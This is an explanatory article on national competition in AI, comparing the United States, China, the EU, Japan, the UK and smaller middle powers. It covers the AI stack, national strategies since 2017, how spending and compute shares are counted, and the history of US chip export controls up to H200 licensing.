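# National competition in AI: the United States, China, the EU, Japan and the UK, and how smaller economies specialise

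## What countries compete over and who competes

National competition in AI is the rivalry among governments over who builds the most capable AI systems, who sells the equipment those systems need, and who gains most from using them. Companies do most of the building, so governments compete largely through them, by funding research, buying computers, writing rules and deciding which foreigners may buy what. The United States and China lead by a wide margin. The European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and many other countries spend much less and have had to decide what to attempt at home and what to buy abroad.

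### The AI stack

A chatbot depends on a series of industries that policy writers call the AI stack. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chip designer Nvidia, gave a popular version of the idea at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, describing AI as "a five-layer cake" of energy, chips, cloud data centres, models and applications (Quartz, 2026). Huang sells chips to the people who build the lower layers, so he benefits if governments think of AI as national infrastructure. Analysts without this commercial interest use a similar list, but usually add data, meaning the text, images and records from which models learn.

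Energy is the most basic input to AI. The world's AI data centres had a power capacity of 29.6 gigawatts by 2025, about as much as New York state uses at its peak, according to *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, a yearly statistical survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). American data centres use more energy than those of any other region. Countries with cheap power can use it to attract data centres. Chatham House, a London research institute for international affairs, gives the example of the United Arab Emirates, which will host a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT.

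Chips turn that power into compute, the processing capacity that developers use to train and run models. Nvidia's designs account for over 60% of the world's AI compute. Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, and China's Huawei holds a small but growing share. Nvidia designs chips but does not manufacture them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Its factories are the clearest example of a chokepoint, a part of the supply chain with so few suppliers that losing one stops everyone downstream. TSMC began production at an American site in 2025, which spreads the risk a little.

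The chips sit in data centres, and here the United States leads with 5,427, more than ten times as many as any other country. (That is a count of sites, and says little about how much AI hardware each one holds.)

Nobody has a good way to rank countries on data. China's government listed "massive data resources" among the country's advantages as early as 2017. Elsewhere, governments compete mostly by controlling where data may go. Data localisation measures are rules that keep data inside a country or restrict its transfer abroad. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), another chapter of the AI Index, counts 77 of them in East Asia and the Pacific by 2024, against 3 in North America, whose companies benefit most when data flows freely.

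Countries compete most visibly over models. The research group Epoch AI keeps a hand-picked list of "notable" models, chosen for advancing the state of the art, for historical importance or for high citation rates. In 2025 American institutions produced 50 of these, Chinese institutions 30, South Korean institutions 5, and British, French and Canadian institutions one each. American and Chinese models are closer in quality than in number. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek briefly matched the best American one in February 2025, and that the best American model led by 2.7% in March 2026.

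Applications, the top layer, are the products and services that people use. China leads in installing industrial robots, a large class of applications. But the layer overall is much less concentrated than chips or models, and small countries can compete in it. Estonia is strong in educational technology, and Israel in security and defence.

### Building, supplying and using

Countries compete in three activities that cut across these layers: building frontier models, supplying what the builders need, and putting finished models to work.

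A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The models that qualify change as the technology improves, but lawmakers need a fixed threshold. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general model that developers can adapt to many uses) trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) applied that threshold to estimates of training compute as of July 2026. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada, which both train and release general-purpose models, fell below it. Training compute is only a rough measure of what a model can do, but it is one of the few things that outsiders can estimate. Chatham House judges that only the United States and China are trying to dominate the frontier.

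A country can be important in AI as a supplier without building a frontier model. Taiwan's importance comes from TSMC's factories, and TSMC earns money whichever of its customers builds the best model. Its customers' dependence also gives it some power, but this power is small unless the supplier is very hard to replace.

A country can also gain from AI by using it well. A hospital or a car factory may raise its productivity with a model that an American company trained, and the country pays only for access. But that access can end or come with conditions. Many governments also worry about the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American authorities compel companies based in the United States to hand over data stored abroad.

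This worry is behind much of the interest in sovereign AI, meaning AI capacity that a country can keep using on its own terms if foreign suppliers or governments withdraw access. Stanford HAI defines it more broadly as a state's capacity to make independent decisions about how AI is developed, used and governed, and divides it into infrastructure, data, models, applications and talent. A country can be sovereign in one of these and dependent in another. Nvidia, for example, helps domestic telecoms companies build "AI factories" in their own countries. The government gets a data centre on its own soil but depends on a foreign company to replace the chips.

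South Korea's lead strategist has called for "full-stack" sovereignty, in which no critical part of the AI system depends on a foreign company or government. Most governments aim for less than that. The UK's plan combines computing that the state owns or allocates, private computing in Britain, and computing abroad through partners. Chatham House considers a fully homegrown British system unrealistic for economic and practical reasons.

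### National strategies since 2017

Canada usually gets the credit for the first national AI strategy. In March 2017 its government committed $125 million to attract and keep researchers, mostly through three institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. Dutton (2018), in *Building an AI World*, called this the first fully funded strategy of its kind, though he was writing for CIFAR, the research organisation that ran it. Blackman (2018), in *The new tech arms race*, began his list with the strategic plan that the Obama administration published in October 2016 and its successor largely shelved. Japan followed Canada within days. On 31 March 2017 a government council announced a roadmap for AI research and its industrialisation, according to *Holding Second Joint Symposium on Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2017), from Japan's Ministry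 of Internal Affairs and Communications. The council's priorities were productivity, health and welfare, and mobility, with information security as a part of all three.

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, in which it called AI "a new focus of international competition" (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). Under the plan, China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The State Council also listed high-end chips and key equipment among the things China lacked, and chips are still where China trails most visibly.

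Europe followed within a year. The British government commissioned a review from the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the former IBM executive Jérôme Pesenti, which appeared in October 2017. The UK government's *AI Sector Deal* (2018), since withdrawn, took up many of the review's 18 recommendations. France announced its strategy in March 2018. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published a European strategy in April 2018 and, in December, its *Coordinated plan on artificial intelligence* (2018), which set out joint action on investment, data, talent and trust.

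The United States was late to adopt a national AI strategy. When Dutton counted 18 strategies in November 2018, he grouped the United States and Russia separately because both funded a good deal of AI research, much of it through their militaries, but neither had a coordinated plan. In February 2019, President Trump's *Executive Order on Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* launched the American AI Initiative, which it describes as a "coordinated Federal Government strategy". American companies were already ahead, which suggests that having a strategy is only loosely connected to having an AI industry.

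The early strategies had little in common. Of the 18 that Dutton covered, nine had funding and the rest were guiding documents. Canada and South Korea concentrated on research and talent, while Australia, Denmark, Singapore and Taiwan prioritised the use of AI by private companies.

Emerging economies accounted for more than half of the national AI strategies adopted in 2024, by Stanford HAI's count. Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Sri Lanka, Nepal, Costa Rica and Jamaica are among the countries with new strategies, and Mexico and South Africa were preparing theirs. Stanford HAI warns that its data record what governments have published, not what they have carried out. Richer countries have meanwhile moved on to laws, supply chains and national control. Japan passed a law in 2025 to promote AI research and use. That December, the United States launched Pax Silica, a declaration with partner countries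 on secure supply chains for AI hardware. Canada, whose first strategy was about professors, has a new one, *AI for All*, which the Government of Canada's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* page presents as a way to give the country "more control over its future".

### The five main competitors

**The United States** has the leading model developers, the leading chip designer and most of the data centres. Private companies pay for nearly all of this. In 2025 the federal government removed rules it considered obstacles, and it restricts the sale of advanced chips to countries it regards as a threat. The country depends on Taiwan to manufacture the chips, and it also depends on foreign talent. No country has more AI researchers and developers, but the number who move to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017.

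**China** ranks second in models and first in research publications, citations, patents and industrial robots. It has 85 AI supercomputers that the state owns or shares with private partners, more than any other country or region. Its government talks about leading the world in AI, but Chatham House thinks its practical priority is to spread less advanced AI through everyday life.

**The European Union** has 27 member states, about 450 million people and some of the world's strictest AI rules, but it is far behind in models. It has also long been short of private money. Digital Watch's *European Commission presents a Coordinated Plan on AI* noted that the Commission was already warning in 2018 that Europe lagged in private AI investment. Public money has partly filled the gap. State-backed AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia, a region that includes the UK and other non-members, rose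 from 3 in 2018 to 44 in 2025. But private clusters hold most of the world's large-scale AI compute, so Europe has been growing fastest in the smaller sector. The EU's size also helps it less than it might seem, because the Commission can coordinate national strategies but cannot replace them. France and Germany each have their own, and a European plan works only as far as their governments follow it.

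**Japan** has a shrinking workforce, and its government sees AI as a solution that can build on the country's strong robotics industry. A 2025 AI law set up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister. Recent deals with Nvidia are meant both to spread the use of AI and to develop it within Japan.

**The United Kingdom** came fourth of 83 countries in the 2024 Global AI Index from the British media company Tortoise, behind the United States, China and Singapore. It has strong universities and a government body that tests frontier models. By 2025 it had released 229 AI models of all sizes, more than any other European country, but very few were at the frontier.

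### Middle powers

Chatham House sorts countries into two AI superpowers and a group of middle powers that includes Japan, the UK and the EU. In AI policy writing, a middle power is a country that matters as a market, supplier or rule-maker but has no frontier model developer.

The term "middle power" is disputed. Scholars of international relations have used it for much longer than writers on AI, and more broadly. They consider a state's military and material strength, its regional influence, its conduct in international bodies and how its diplomats describe it, but disagree on how to combine these. Writers on AI use the term more narrowly, but not all in the same way. The policy analyst Anton Leicht uses it for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues object that this leaves out countries whose rules matter for other reasons, such as Kenya and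 Nigeria, where officials are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers. Their test is whether a country can regulate a model at the point where a developer creates it. Chatham House's list runs from Singapore, third in the Tortoise index, to Vietnam, 58th, and it is doubtful that a policy suited to one would help the other much.

The UK is the hardest country to classify. Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading AI developers, has its headquarters in London, and in a 2018 UK government press release a minister named DeepMind among the big names in AI that Britain was home to. Judged only by head offices, the UK would be a frontier country. But DeepMind has belonged to Google since 2014, and Stanford HAI counts its research under Google when it ranks organisations. Google's American parent company, Alphabet, controls DeepMind's budget and can decide where its computers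 are located and where its models are sold. British ministers can regulate DeepMind's London offices and benefit from having its researchers nearby, but they could not count on access to its models if Washington or Alphabet decided to withhold them. Judged by ownership, the UK is therefore a middle power, though an unusually well-placed one.

For most purposes, the more useful distinction is between the United States and China, which can spend heavily on every layer of the AI stack, and smaller economies, including rich ones such as Japan and the UK, which cannot. Many of these smaller economies specialise, concentrating money and talent on one layer or field of AI and buying the rest from abroad. Whether that works is an open question. A country that specialises may earn a secure income and some bargaining power, or its speciality may prove easy to replace, leaving it dependent on foreign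 suppliers for everything else it needs.

Rivals who fear falling behind may cut safety precautions to save time, a pressure known as race dynamics. The other open question is whether having two leading countries and many smaller specialists makes this pressure stronger or weaker. Smaller economies might restrain the leaders through the parts they supply, the rules they write or the tests they run, but they might equally help one side go faster by providing money and markets as its customers and allies.

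## How much each country spends, and how the figures are counted

The most widely quoted comparison of national AI spending comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). In 2025 private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, a ratio of 23 to 1. But people often confuse private investment with capital expenditure (company spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips), public budgets, and the totals that governments and companies announce, which often mix money in hand with money they hope someone else will provide. The American lead over China is much smaller in capital expenditure, somewhere between 5 and 7 to 1.

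### Private investment in AI companies

Stanford HAI takes these figures from Quid's database of investment deals, which covers financing events, such as venture capital and private equity rounds, for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. Stanford HAI also publishes a larger total, "corporate investment", which reached $581.7 billion worldwide in 2025. This is a worse measure of what countries put into AI because it includes $214.4 billion of mergers and acquisitions, where much of the money only moves from one set of owners to another.

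A count of deals misses what companies spend on AI out of their own profits. Quid records no deal when Google funds DeepMind, or when Alibaba and Tencent fund their own model teams, because no outside investor is involved. Deals are also counted under the country of the company that receives the money, so if a Japanese bank buys shares in a Californian start-up, the American total goes up.

A few giant deals dominate the American figure. OpenAI's $40 billion round, announced in March 2025, was more than three times all the investment Quid recorded for China that year. From 2013 to 2025, the American total was less than six times China's ($757.3 billion against $131.8 billion).

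Stanford HAI reports $20.9 billion for Europe as a region but gives no total for the EU. Its country figures put the EU's total between $10.4 billion and $15.0 billion, close to China's. The lower figure is the sum for the four largest EU recipients (France, Germany, Belgium and Sweden). The upper figure is the European total minus the UK's $5.9 billion, and it still includes non-members such as Switzerland. Japan attracted $1.1 billion, slightly less than Belgium.

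### The state money missing from the Chinese figure

Quid's figures do not account for government guidance funds, through which the Chinese state does much of its investing. Public authorities set up these funds to earn a return and to steer capital towards industries the government favours. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that the funds invested $912 billion in companies of all kinds between 2000 and 2023, including $184 billion in AI companies. The $184 billion is more than all the private investment in Chinese AI that Quid recorded from 2013 to 2025.

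Adding the $184 billion to Quid's Chinese total would cut the long-run American lead from nearly 6 to 1 to about 2.4 to 1. This correction is rough because guidance funds often invest alongside private partners, so some deals may appear in both counts. But the estimate also stops in 2023 and leaves out other kinds of help, such as loans from state banks and cheap land or electricity from local governments.

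The correction makes less difference to the figure for a single recent year. $184 billion spread evenly over 24 years is about $7.7 billion a year. Adding that to the $12.4 billion for 2025 gives about $20 billion, one-fourteenth of the American figure. The funds probably invested more in recent years than in the early 2000s, but they would have had to put more than $80 billion into AI in 2025 alone to bring the ratio down to 3 to 1.

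### Capital expenditure

Capital expenditure is easier to check, because listed companies must report it. Four American companies expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, according to the investor guidance added up in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. Together they had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September. These figures leave out Oracle, another large builder of AI data centres.

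Not all of this money goes to AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, and its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion that the company spent in the third quarter. The total also misses some AI spending, because companies rent data centres as well as build them. Meta owns only 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that will cost about $41 billion, and it will lease the finished sites. Spending is also assigned to a company's home country, wherever the money is spent, so the $17.5 billion that Microsoft has pledged for AI infrastructure in India will count as American capital expenditure.

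Published figures sometimes conflict. Stanford HAI puts Google's capital expenditure for 2025 at more than $150 billion. That is hard to believe, because Fitzgerald's numbers imply that Google spent about $24 billion in the third quarter, which suggests a total nearer $100 billion for the year.

*China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026) summarises the most useful count for China, by the American research firm Rhodium Group. Rhodium expects 13 listed Chinese companies to spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025. It puts China's build-out at 15–20% of the American level, and $139 billion is about 19% of the four American companies' guidance. The comparison is inexact because Rhodium counts only AI infrastructure, while the American guidance also includes other spending. Rhodium's count also leaves out ByteDance, the company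 behind TikTok and one of China's leading model developers, because it is not listed.

The dollar figure for China depends partly on the exchange rate. The $139 billion assumes about 6.7 yuan to the dollar, while City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars*, from the same season, used about 7.1, which would give $131 billion. Chinese spending is rising quickly at either rate. Tencent's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 was 81.4 billion yuan, more than in the whole of 2025, and Alibaba's rose 60% to 50.5 billion. Together they still spent less than a tenth of what the four American companies spent that quarter. Rhodium forecasts $193 billion for China in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four American companies will probably spend a trillion dollars. If both are right, the ratio of Chinese to American spending will hardly change.

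### Public budgets

Governments fund AI through research grants, contracts, loans, tax relief and shares in companies, and no international body adds these up on one basis. Stanford HAI has tried to do so for the United States and Europe, using procurement records for both and grant data only for the United States. It found $20.4 billion of American federal spending from 2013 to 2024, including about $5.9 billion in 2024. European governments committed $3.7 billion in contracts over the same period, including $1.6 billion by the UK.

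Stanford HAI keeps the American and European figures separate, and they are not directly comparable. The American figures are obligations, the sums that agencies committed in particular transactions. Many European contracts are framework agreements, which set a maximum for years of future purchases. The records often show only that maximum, which makes the European figures too high. But Stanford HAI also had no systematic data on European grants, which makes the figures much too low, since grants made up 86% of American federal AI spending in 2024.

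Comparisons of AI spending can mislead if they ignore differences in how countries count it. The British government awarded $454 million in AI contracts in 2024, about two-thirds of the $690 million awarded by the American government. The real gap is probably wider, because public procurement databases leave out classified work. The Department of Defense accounted for 74% of the American contract spending that Stanford HAI could identify in 2024, a total that includes a flexible type of agreement outside normal procurement rules.

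No comparable spending series exists for China, where guidance funds, state banks and local governments do much of what grant agencies do elsewhere. Many of their investments are supposed to earn a return. Japan's government has capped its support for AI at 1 trillion yen (about $6.1 billion) over five years.

### Announced totals

Announced totals are usually the largest figures and the least reliable, since they come from press releases and nobody audits them. In January 2025, OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX announced the Stargate project at the White House. They planned to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion of private money in American data centres by 2029. In March 2025, China announced a $138 billion state venture capital fund, but AI is only one of the technologies it will support. The European Commission hopes to raise €20 billion from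 public and private sources for the EU's AI gigafactories, a planned group of very large data centres.

Adding announced totals to the other figures can count the same money several times. Suppose investors buy $10 billion of new shares in OpenAI, which Quid records as private investment. OpenAI then pays the money to Oracle under their five-year, $300 billion cloud contract, and Oracle spends it on a data centre, which counts as capital expenditure. If the data centre is part of Stargate, the project's announced total also includes the $10 billion, which has now been counted three times.

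### Shares of the world's compute

Another approach is to measure what the money bought. Epoch AI uses customs records and data on domestic production to estimate where AI chips end up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. An earlier Epoch AI inventory of large computing clusters put the shares in May 2025 at about three-quarters for the United States and 15% for China.

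Estimates for China differ because each method misses something:

- **Clusters.** An inventory of clusters includes only the ones that outsiders know about. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026), who worked from Epoch AI's data, treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound.
- **Owners.** Epoch AI also counts chips by who bought them. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a set of projections about Europe's AI capacity, uses this count to put China's share at about 11%, measured in electrical power. Measuring in power favours countries with less efficient chips, which use more electricity for the same work.
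- **Smuggling.** The count by owner leaves out chips that entered China in breach of American export controls, as Epoch AI notes in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Its median estimate is that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2025, roughly a third of China's total compute. The range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million.
- **Renting.** Chinese companies rent data centres abroad that are full of Nvidia hardware. A count by location assigns these chips to the host country.

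Given these gaps, 10–15% is a reasonable range for China. The EU has under 5%, according to a chart in *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the Japanese bank MUFG that also draws on Epoch AI. The chart leaves about 5% for all other countries, including Japan and the UK.

The number of data centres is a much worse measure. Quartz reports 449 in China and about 525 each in Germany and the UK. By that count the UK is ahead of China, even though China has several times as much AI compute.

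The table below collects the figures, except for announced totals, which cannot be tied to particular years. A dash means neither Fitzgerald nor Rhodium covers the country's companies.

| | Private investment in AI companies, 2025 | Companies' capital expenditure, 2026 forecast | Public money | Share of world AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $285.9bn | $720–740bn (four companies, all purposes) | $5.9bn in grants and contracts, 2024 | 72% (since 2022) |
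| China | $12.4bn | $139bn (13 listed companies, AI only) | $184bn from guidance funds, 2000–2023 | About 10% (since 2022) |
| EU | $10.4–15.0bn | – | About $0.8bn in contracts, 2024 (all European countries covered except the UK) | Under 5% (2025–26) |
| Japan | $1.1bn | – | Up to $1.2bn a year for five years | Within the 5% left for other countries (2025–26) |
| United Kingdom | $5.9bn | – | $0.45bn in contracts, 2024 | Within the same 5% (2025–26) |
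| Source | Stanford HAI | Fitzgerald; for China, Rhodium in *China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* | Stanford HAI; for Japan, the government's ceiling | Epoch AI; for the EU, Japan and the UK, MUFG |

### Comparing public programmes with company spending

Newspapers often compare a government's AI programme with the spending of American companies. The comparison requires converting the programme's budget into dollars, dividing it by the number of years it covers, and dividing the result by the companies' annual spending.

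Japan's ceiling of 1 trillion yen is about $6.1 billion at 164 yen to the dollar, or about $1.2 billion a year over five years. That annual amount is 0.17% of $730 billion, the midpoint of the four American companies' combined spending guidance for 2026. Even if only half of the American spending were for AI, the share would be about 0.3%.

But this compares Japanese public money with American private money. The Japanese government's $1.2 billion a year is about a fifth of what American federal agencies spent on AI in 2024, and Japan's economy is about a seventh the size of America's, so Japan's government spends more relative to the size of its economy. The comparison with company spending does show that public money alone could not pay for a Japanese rival to Amazon or Google.

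At $1.15 to the euro, the EU's €20 billion gigafactory figure is $23 billion, which the four companies together spend in less than two weeks. If the money arrived evenly over five years, it would come to $4.6 billion a year, or about 0.6% of the companies' spending. Only part of this would be public. If taxpayers provided a third, the public share would be about $1.5 billion a year, or 0.2% of the companies' spending.

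The UK's $454 million of contracts in 2024 equals 0.06% of the four companies' 2026 guidance. It is fairer to compare spending in the same year. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, and the UK contracts equal 0.18% of that. Company spending has nearly tripled since then, so a government with a level AI budget quickly falls behind by this measure. The UK figure excludes grants, but even a total ten times as large would be only 0.6% of the 2026 guidance.

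### Whether spending predicts capability

The two countries that spend the most also make the best models, so spending matters, but capability does not rise in proportion to it. Private AI investment in the United States is 23 times that in China, yet the US lead in model performance is less than three percentage points (The Next Web, 2026).

That last number is the 2.7% lead reported by Stanford HAI, and it needs some care. It rests on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a score of 1,503, and the best Chinese model, from ByteDance, had 1,464. The gap of 39 points is 2.7% of the lower score. But Arena scores work like chess ratings, where only the difference between two scores means anything. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the lead would shrink to 1.6% without any change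 in the models. The standard formula turns a difference of *d* points into the chance that the higher-rated model wins a vote:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A 39-point gap means voters would prefer the American model to the Chinese one about 56% of the time, which is a real but small lead. Arena measures what people like in a chat, so a model can do well there and still be weaker on long or difficult tasks.

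Several things could explain why so much extra money buys so small a lead. Costs fall quickly, so whoever arrives second pays less. Meta told investors that it expected to make its Muse model more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Followers can also learn directly from leaders. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accuse Chinese developers of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a competitor's model. Quartz notes that the American companies have not published evidence of how much of China's progress this explains. If the accusations are true, some of American companies' spending is helping their rivals.

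American companies also spend heavily on serving customers, which does not make their models more capable. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Much of the extra American capacity therefore serves demand that Chinese companies do not yet have. Spending also takes time to produce better models. The $720–740 billion that American companies are spending this year contributed little to models released by March 2026, so the gap could still widen.

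Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, further weaken the link between what a country spends and the AI it can use. A government that has spent nothing on training can run a capable Chinese or American model on its own computers. It still has to pay for the computers, and the model's owner may decide not to release the next version.

Spending per person predicts capability even less well. Based on rounded population figures, private AI investment in 2025 was about $840 per person in the United States, $350 in Israel, $300 in Singapore, $85 in the UK, and $9 in both China and Japan. Yet China has models close to the best in the world, and Israel and Singapore do not. The pattern is similar for investment as a share of GDP, which was about 0.9% in the United States, 0.6% in Israel, 0.15% in the UK, 0.06% in China and 0.03% in Japan. Training a frontier model costs roughly the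 same in a small country as in a large one, so total spending matters more than spending per person.

Spending is also a poor guide to how widely people use AI. Stanford HAI finds that use of generative AI rises with income per head, but some countries have higher use than their incomes would predict, including Singapore (61% of people) and the United Arab Emirates (54%). The United States, which pays for most of the models used in those two countries, ranks 24th, at 28.3%.

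## How the United States and China turn money into leading models

Private companies build the leading models in both countries, but the two governments play different roles. The American government removes obstacles, buys some of the products and leaves investors to decide which companies grow. The Chinese government invests directly, sets targets for how widely people should use AI, and is trying to replace the American chips that its companies still prefer. Since 2022 the United States has also restricted China's access to advanced chips, and China has recently begun to refuse some that the United States would let it buy.

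### The American route

In the United States, the process starts with private investors. California companies received $218 billion of private AI investment in 2025, more than three-quarters of the national total, according to The Next Web. The models also come from a small group of companies. Stanford HAI counted 19 notable models from OpenAI that year and 12 from Google, but only one worldwide from universities working alone.

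A start-up such as OpenAI raises billions of dollars and spends much of it renting computers from cloud companies. Those companies build their data centres largely with profits from older businesses such as advertising and online retail. Google trains its own models in its own data centres. Because shareholders carry the risk, a company can begin a costly training run without government approval, years before it earns the money back. The weakness is that investors could lose confidence, and the US federal AI budget of about $6 billion a year could not replace their money.

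American companies also design the chips, and American customers can buy each new generation as soon as it appears. Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, came out between 2022 and 2024. The faster Blackwell generation followed, and Nvidia is not allowed to sell it to China.

Federal policy became more active in July 2025, when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, a list of more than 90 measures on innovation, infrastructure and international policy. President Trump signed three executive orders the same day to carry out parts of it. In one, he told federal agencies to shorten environmental reviews for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and to offer them federal land. States, counties and electricity companies control many of the causes of delay, including zoning and grid connections, which limits how much the order can help.

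The US government has also become a customer. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A month later OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to federal agencies for a dollar a year. These sums are tiny compared with the companies' costs, but the companies gain a prestigious customer and the chance that civil servants will come to depend on their products.

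Another of the July orders created an export programme. The Commerce Department invites groups of American companies to offer foreign buyers a package of chips, data centres, models and applications, which federal lenders can help finance. The reasoning is that a country that builds on American technology will keep buying it. Washington's supply-chain declaration, Pax Silica, serves a similar purpose.

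The US government's export controls conflict with its efforts to promote chip exports. It wants Southeast Asian countries to depend on American chips, but the controls give them a reason to worry about doing so. The region is one of Nvidia's most lucrative markets. Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, though that figure includes some sales to Taiwan and China. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began to require licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, and Nvidia stopped its partners' shipments there while it worked out how to comply.

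### The Chinese route

The Chinese state invests mainly through guidance funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023. A ministry or city government makes the first investment, recruits state banks and state-owned companies as partners, and appoints managers who buy shares in companies that fit official priorities. The largest guidance fund for chips began its third phase in 2024 with 344 billion yuan, or about $48 billion. Managers can wait years for a profit, which suits chip factories. But dozens of cities have backed the same fashionable industries and wasted much of that money.

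These funds have contributed fairly little to the best-known Chinese models. DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, and Alibaba and ByteDance pay for their models with profits from shopping and video. State money has mattered more for the chips and data centres behind the models and for the models' customers.

The government tries to create those customers through AI Plus, a programme the State Council launched in August 2025. It wants AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Ministries and provinces turn these targets into their own plans, and state-owned companies, schools and hospitals then start buying. Developers gain customers and learn from how people use their products. But officials can meet a usage target without achieving anything useful, for example by installing a chatbot that nobody needs.

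China's 15th five-year plan runs from 2026 to 2030. The Communist Party's recommendations for it, published in October 2025, combine AI Plus across the economy with "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools and basic software. The party evidently wants both wide use of AI and technological independence.

China is still some way from independence in chips. Huawei designs the country's leading AI chips, but Chinese factories cannot buy the most advanced Dutch lithography machines, which print the circuits, so they make fewer and less efficient chips. CNA reports that the leading Chinese developers still rely heavily on Nvidia for their flagship models, particularly in the early stage of training, which uses the most compute. Domestic chips are easier to use for running a finished model than for training one.

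Many Chinese companies release their models with open weights. DeepSeek's R1 made the approach famous in January 2025. Moonshot AI followed in November with Kimi K2 Thinking, which the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged the most capable Chinese model at its release (CAISI, 2025). DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 that July.

Giving models away makes sense for a company that is short of chips. Other companies that host the model pay for the computers, and the developer gains a worldwide reputation that it could not have afforded to build by serving users itself. Foreign customers who would not send their data to China can run the model on their own machines. In September 2026, the Saudi company Humain launched a platform built on a Chinese open model, Business Standard reported. But the developer earns little from these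 users.

Open release also depends on foreign governments allowing it. Chinese developers fear that Washington will restrict or ban their open models, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. A ban could stop American companies from using or hosting the models, but it could not remove copies already downloaded.

### How the chip controls are meant to work

An export control is a government rule that forbids the sale of a technology to foreigners or requires a license for it. The United States first applied such controls to AI chips sold to China in October 2022. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips working together. A developer with fewer or slower chips has to train a smaller model, wait longer or spend more on electricity. The controls can therefore delay Chinese developers, but probably cannot stop them.

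The US government restricts chipmaking machines as well as finished chips, because restricting chips alone would achieve little if China could make its own. Many of these machines, and the most advanced factories, are outside the United States, so American officials claim authority over foreign products made with American technology. This is why TSMC cannot freely make advanced chips for Chinese designers. In December 2024, officials added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI processor, to the restrictions. The aims that year were to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry (Squire Patton Boggs, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, 2024).

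Companies have adapted to each version of the rules. Nvidia responded to the 2022 limits with the A800 and H800, slightly weakened chips made for China. The government restricted both in an October 2023 update, which Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) describes as an effort to close loopholes. Nvidia then designed the H20, which fell below the new limits and was poor at training models but good at running them.

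### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell even the H20 in China, which in practice stopped sales. The administration reversed the decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from the chip in China. By then Chinese regulators were questioning Nvidia about possible security risks and discouraging companies from buying the chip, and few sales followed.

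In December 2025 Trump went further and said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. The bureau, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, had presumed that it would refuse licences for such chips. It now considers each application, provided that:

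- sales to China do not delay orders from American customers or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve them;
- shipments of a product to China and Macau do not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States;
- the Chinese buyer screens anyone who uses the chips remotely;
- an independent American laboratory tests the chips before export.

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips bound for China first go to the United States for testing, where the government collects a 25% import tariff on them. Officials defended the change as a way to strengthen the American technology industry. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

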